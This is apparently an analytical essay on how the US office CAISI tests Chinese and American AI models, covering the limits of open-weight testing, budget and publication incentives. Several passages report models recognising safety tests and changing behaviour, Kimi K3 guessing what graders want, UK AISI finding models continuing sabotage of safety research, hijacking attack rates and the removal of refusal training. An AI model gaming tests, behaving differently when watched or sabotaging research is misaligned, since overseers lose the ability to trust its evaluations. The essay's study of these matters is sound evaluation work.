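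Not having the training data limits what CAISI can conclude from its public benchmarks. If it had the data, it could search for the SWE-Bench tasks and find out whether V4 Pro was trained on them. Instead, it has to compare scores on public and private tests, and a difference between them can have causes other than training on the public tasks. CAISI also cannot tell from the weights alone whether a developer trained its model on the outputs of an American one.

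CAISI's tests of downloaded copies also leave out any filters Z.ai or DeepSeek uses in its own service. Those filters could make the hosted product safer than the copy CAISI tested, or more censored on political subjects.

Unreleased models are the most serious gap for a government that wants early warning. CAISI can test an American model before its release if the company agrees, but it usually has to wait for a Chinese developer to publish the weights. Z.ai decided on its own to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If it had never released them, CAISI would have had to rely on the hosted version. A Chinese developer could also build a much more dangerous model for its own use or for the Chinese government, and CAISI's method would reveal nothing about it.

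### A lower bound on misuse

CAISI could have tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, since it had the weights and needed nobody's permission. It chose to keep the model's refusal training in place in every test, so its misuse results are only a lower bound.

How far the safeguard test results understate the risk depends on the task. GLM-5.2 never refused on the test's ten ExploitBench tasks, so removing its refusals would probably have made little difference there. But it refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and a modified copy might have answered nearly all of them. In that case, the low compliance rate CAISI reported would be a very poor measure of the risk from a skilled criminal.

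CAISI could have reported results for both the original model and a version modified to remove its refusals, along with how long the modification took and what it cost. The modified version is more relevant to a government worried about weapons or cyberattacks. There are still reasonable arguments for testing only the original. Most users run the model as they find it, and a company choosing a chatbot needs to know how that version behaves. Removing refusals can also damage a model's other abilities, so the modified version's results would depend partly on how well CAISI had removed them.

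The original GLM-5.2 is a reasonable choice for the capability comparison, because CAISI also left the refusal training in the American models. It disabled only their filters, and GLM-5.2 had no filters to disable. Both GLM-5.2 and the American models could therefore have lost some points through refusals.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, warns that this awareness could hide dangerous abilities or tendencies that would appear in real use.

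Neo Research, a safety testing company in Singapore, measured evaluation awareness in Chinese models in 2026. It used an Anthropic test in which the model faces a fictional threat to its goals or continued operation. Neo Research found that the models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

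Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent, compared with almost 80 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 percent, according to MEXC. V4 Pro sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. The researchers attributed its low score to weaker reasoning, not to better alignment with what its developers wanted.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the models also adjusted their behaviour. The percentages don't show how often they did so, because a model can recognise a test without changing how it acts. A high score could also mean that the scenario was unconvincing. Anthropic's test is popular, so some models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

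These findings are directly relevant to CAISI's safeguard tests, which included Kimi K2.6 and V4 Pro. HijackEval uses invented emails and documents, and a model might recognize that they are artificial. GLM-5.2's perfect record against public hijacking attacks could be partly due to the model suspecting a test, which it would not do in a real office. GLM 5.1's score of 39 percent makes this plausible for its successor but is not evidence that it happened, and CAISI did not report checking for it.

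Evaluation awareness could also distort the comparison between American and Chinese models. If Claude models recognise tests more often than Chinese ones, and recognising a test makes a model behave more safely, CAISI would overestimate how much safer the Claude models are. This would affect only their trained refusals, since a separate filter blocks the same request whether or not the model recognises a test.

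The effect of awareness on capability scores is less clear. A model could deliberately do badly, but Neo Research's figures are not evidence of that. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, describes almost the opposite behaviour in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*. It read Kimi K3's records from 2,544 test runs and found that the model spent much of its time trying to guess what the grader wanted, even when there was no grader. Kimi K3 referred to the test set-up in about 61 percent of runs, compared with 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. This habit might raise a benchmark score without making the model more useful, or it might waste tokens and lower the score.

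The two figures of about 60 percent for Kimi models are not comparable, because Neo Research looked for recognition of a safety test and LatchBio looked for references to grading. Both figures also seem to depend on what the models wrote while reasoning, so they would be too low for a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

Public weights also let a tester examine a model's internal activity. In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier to recognise a pattern in that activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applies this method to evaluation awareness. CAISI could do the same with GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, but it would need OpenAI to provide access for GPT-5.5. This is one of the few areas in which CAISI could study a Chinese model more thoroughly than an American one.

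### Whether the skill transfers to closed American models

Much of CAISI's experience with Chinese models should help it test American ones. In July 2026, it ran the same tasks on both with the same agent software, and it reads the logs the same way whichever country a model comes from. PortBench and HijackEval would work equally well in an evaluation of GPT-5.5 alone.

CAISI has also tested American models in their own right. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That month CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with testing agreements. The companies provide versions with weaker safeguards for these tests, so in some respects CAISI can do more with an American model than with a Chinese one.

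But CAISI would not have the same independence in testing a closed model. The tester has to send questions to the developer's servers, the developer can change the model during the test, and the tester usually sees only a summary of the model's reasoning. If a company refused to cooperate, CAISI could still test the public product through an ordinary account. This would show how well the filters worked, but CAISI might not be able to tell what the model could do without them. The company could also close the account.

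CAISI's skill at setting up a model on its own servers is of little use for testing a closed product, which requires other skills, such as finding attacks that get past several filters at once. CAISI has some of these skills. In its account of their work together, OpenAI describes joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse and tests of complete products for security flaws. But OpenAI cooperated, so this work does not show how well CAISI would do against an unwilling company.

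### Staff and money

CAISI's budget limits how much of this it can do. IFP put the budget at about $15 million a year: $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2026, and $5 million a year from a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP also estimated that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing, managers or contractors.

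Running the tests is cheap by comparison. The Japanese institute's corrected ExploitBench run on GLM-5.3 cost about $679 in computing, while a day of such an employee's time costs roughly $1,400 in pay and overheads. CAISI needs money mainly for people who can build new tests and interpret the results. A small office can therefore publish a useful evaluation of a Chinese model every few months but would struggle to examine every important model from both countries in depth.

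The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, partly to pay for evaluations of Chinese models. IFP thought this was about enough for a limited office, but estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for all its AI readiness tasks under the AI Action Plan. IFP is campaigning for a larger CAISI, so its figure is not neutral, but others in Washington also thought the office needed more money. Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, said it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

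More money could pay for better tests of public products and more work on open weights, including searching for backdoors, which IFP describes as an unsolved research problem. It would not remove the need for companies' consent.

### Would CAISI be as blunt about American models?

The best evidence that CAISI might publish blunt findings about American models comes from before it took that name. In January 2025, as the AI Safety Institute, it reported that its new attack had hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81 percent of attempts. The report named the model and was as blunt as anything the office later published about DeepSeek. The office had also published joint evaluations of American models with its British counterpart.

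CAISI has also included unwelcome facts about American models in its reports on Chinese ones. For instance, it reported that gpt-oss was not clearly better than DeepSeek's models at resisting hijacking. Its ExploitBench results also show that, with filters off, Mythos Preview was far more capable of attacking a browser than GLM-5.2. CAISI presented this as an American lead, but it also indicates how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it or got past its filters.

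CAISI had run dozens of evaluations by June 2026, but NIST's list of the office's publications up to that month includes no separate evaluation of an American model from after it was renamed CAISI. Its findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's products appeared as examples of successful cooperation. OpenAI described the results on its own products as "real-world security improvements", while NIST used the words "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title for the DeepSeek evaluation.

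Some of this difference is reasonable. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted product before anyone publishes the flaw, so the published report can include the improvement. DeepSeek cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the people using them need a warning. But this does not explain why CAISI published no overall success rates for attacks on the improved American products, which customers would also find useful.

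CAISI has reasons to avoid embarrassing American companies. The companies can end their voluntary agreements with CAISI, and the Commerce Department has ordered it to support American dominance in AI. According to MeriTalk, CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. This shows that the administration influenced the terms on which CAISI tests American models, though it does not prove that the new terms restrict publication.

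The events of June 2026 made publication less likely. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. On June 2, the president issued an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director can decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd. Secrecy can be justified for details that would help attackers, but a hospital choosing a model can't use a classified score. CAISI resumed its reports on Chinese models in July.

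A government tester can publish unfavourable results about closed American models and keep its access, as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company, and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. In later tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued an attempt at sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. The institute named the models and warned that evaluation awareness made the results less certain. However, Britain has less commercial interest than the United States in protecting Anthropic's reputation.

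CAISI could show that it is willing to criticise American models without risking any agreement with developers. It could download gpt-oss, or any newer American open-weight model, and publish an evaluation like the one of GLM-5.2, including the hijacking rates. It would need no company's permission and could reuse its existing tests. NIST left gpt-oss's hijacking results out of its DeepSeek announcement, which suggests that dependence on companies for access is not the only thing keeping CAISI from criticising American models.
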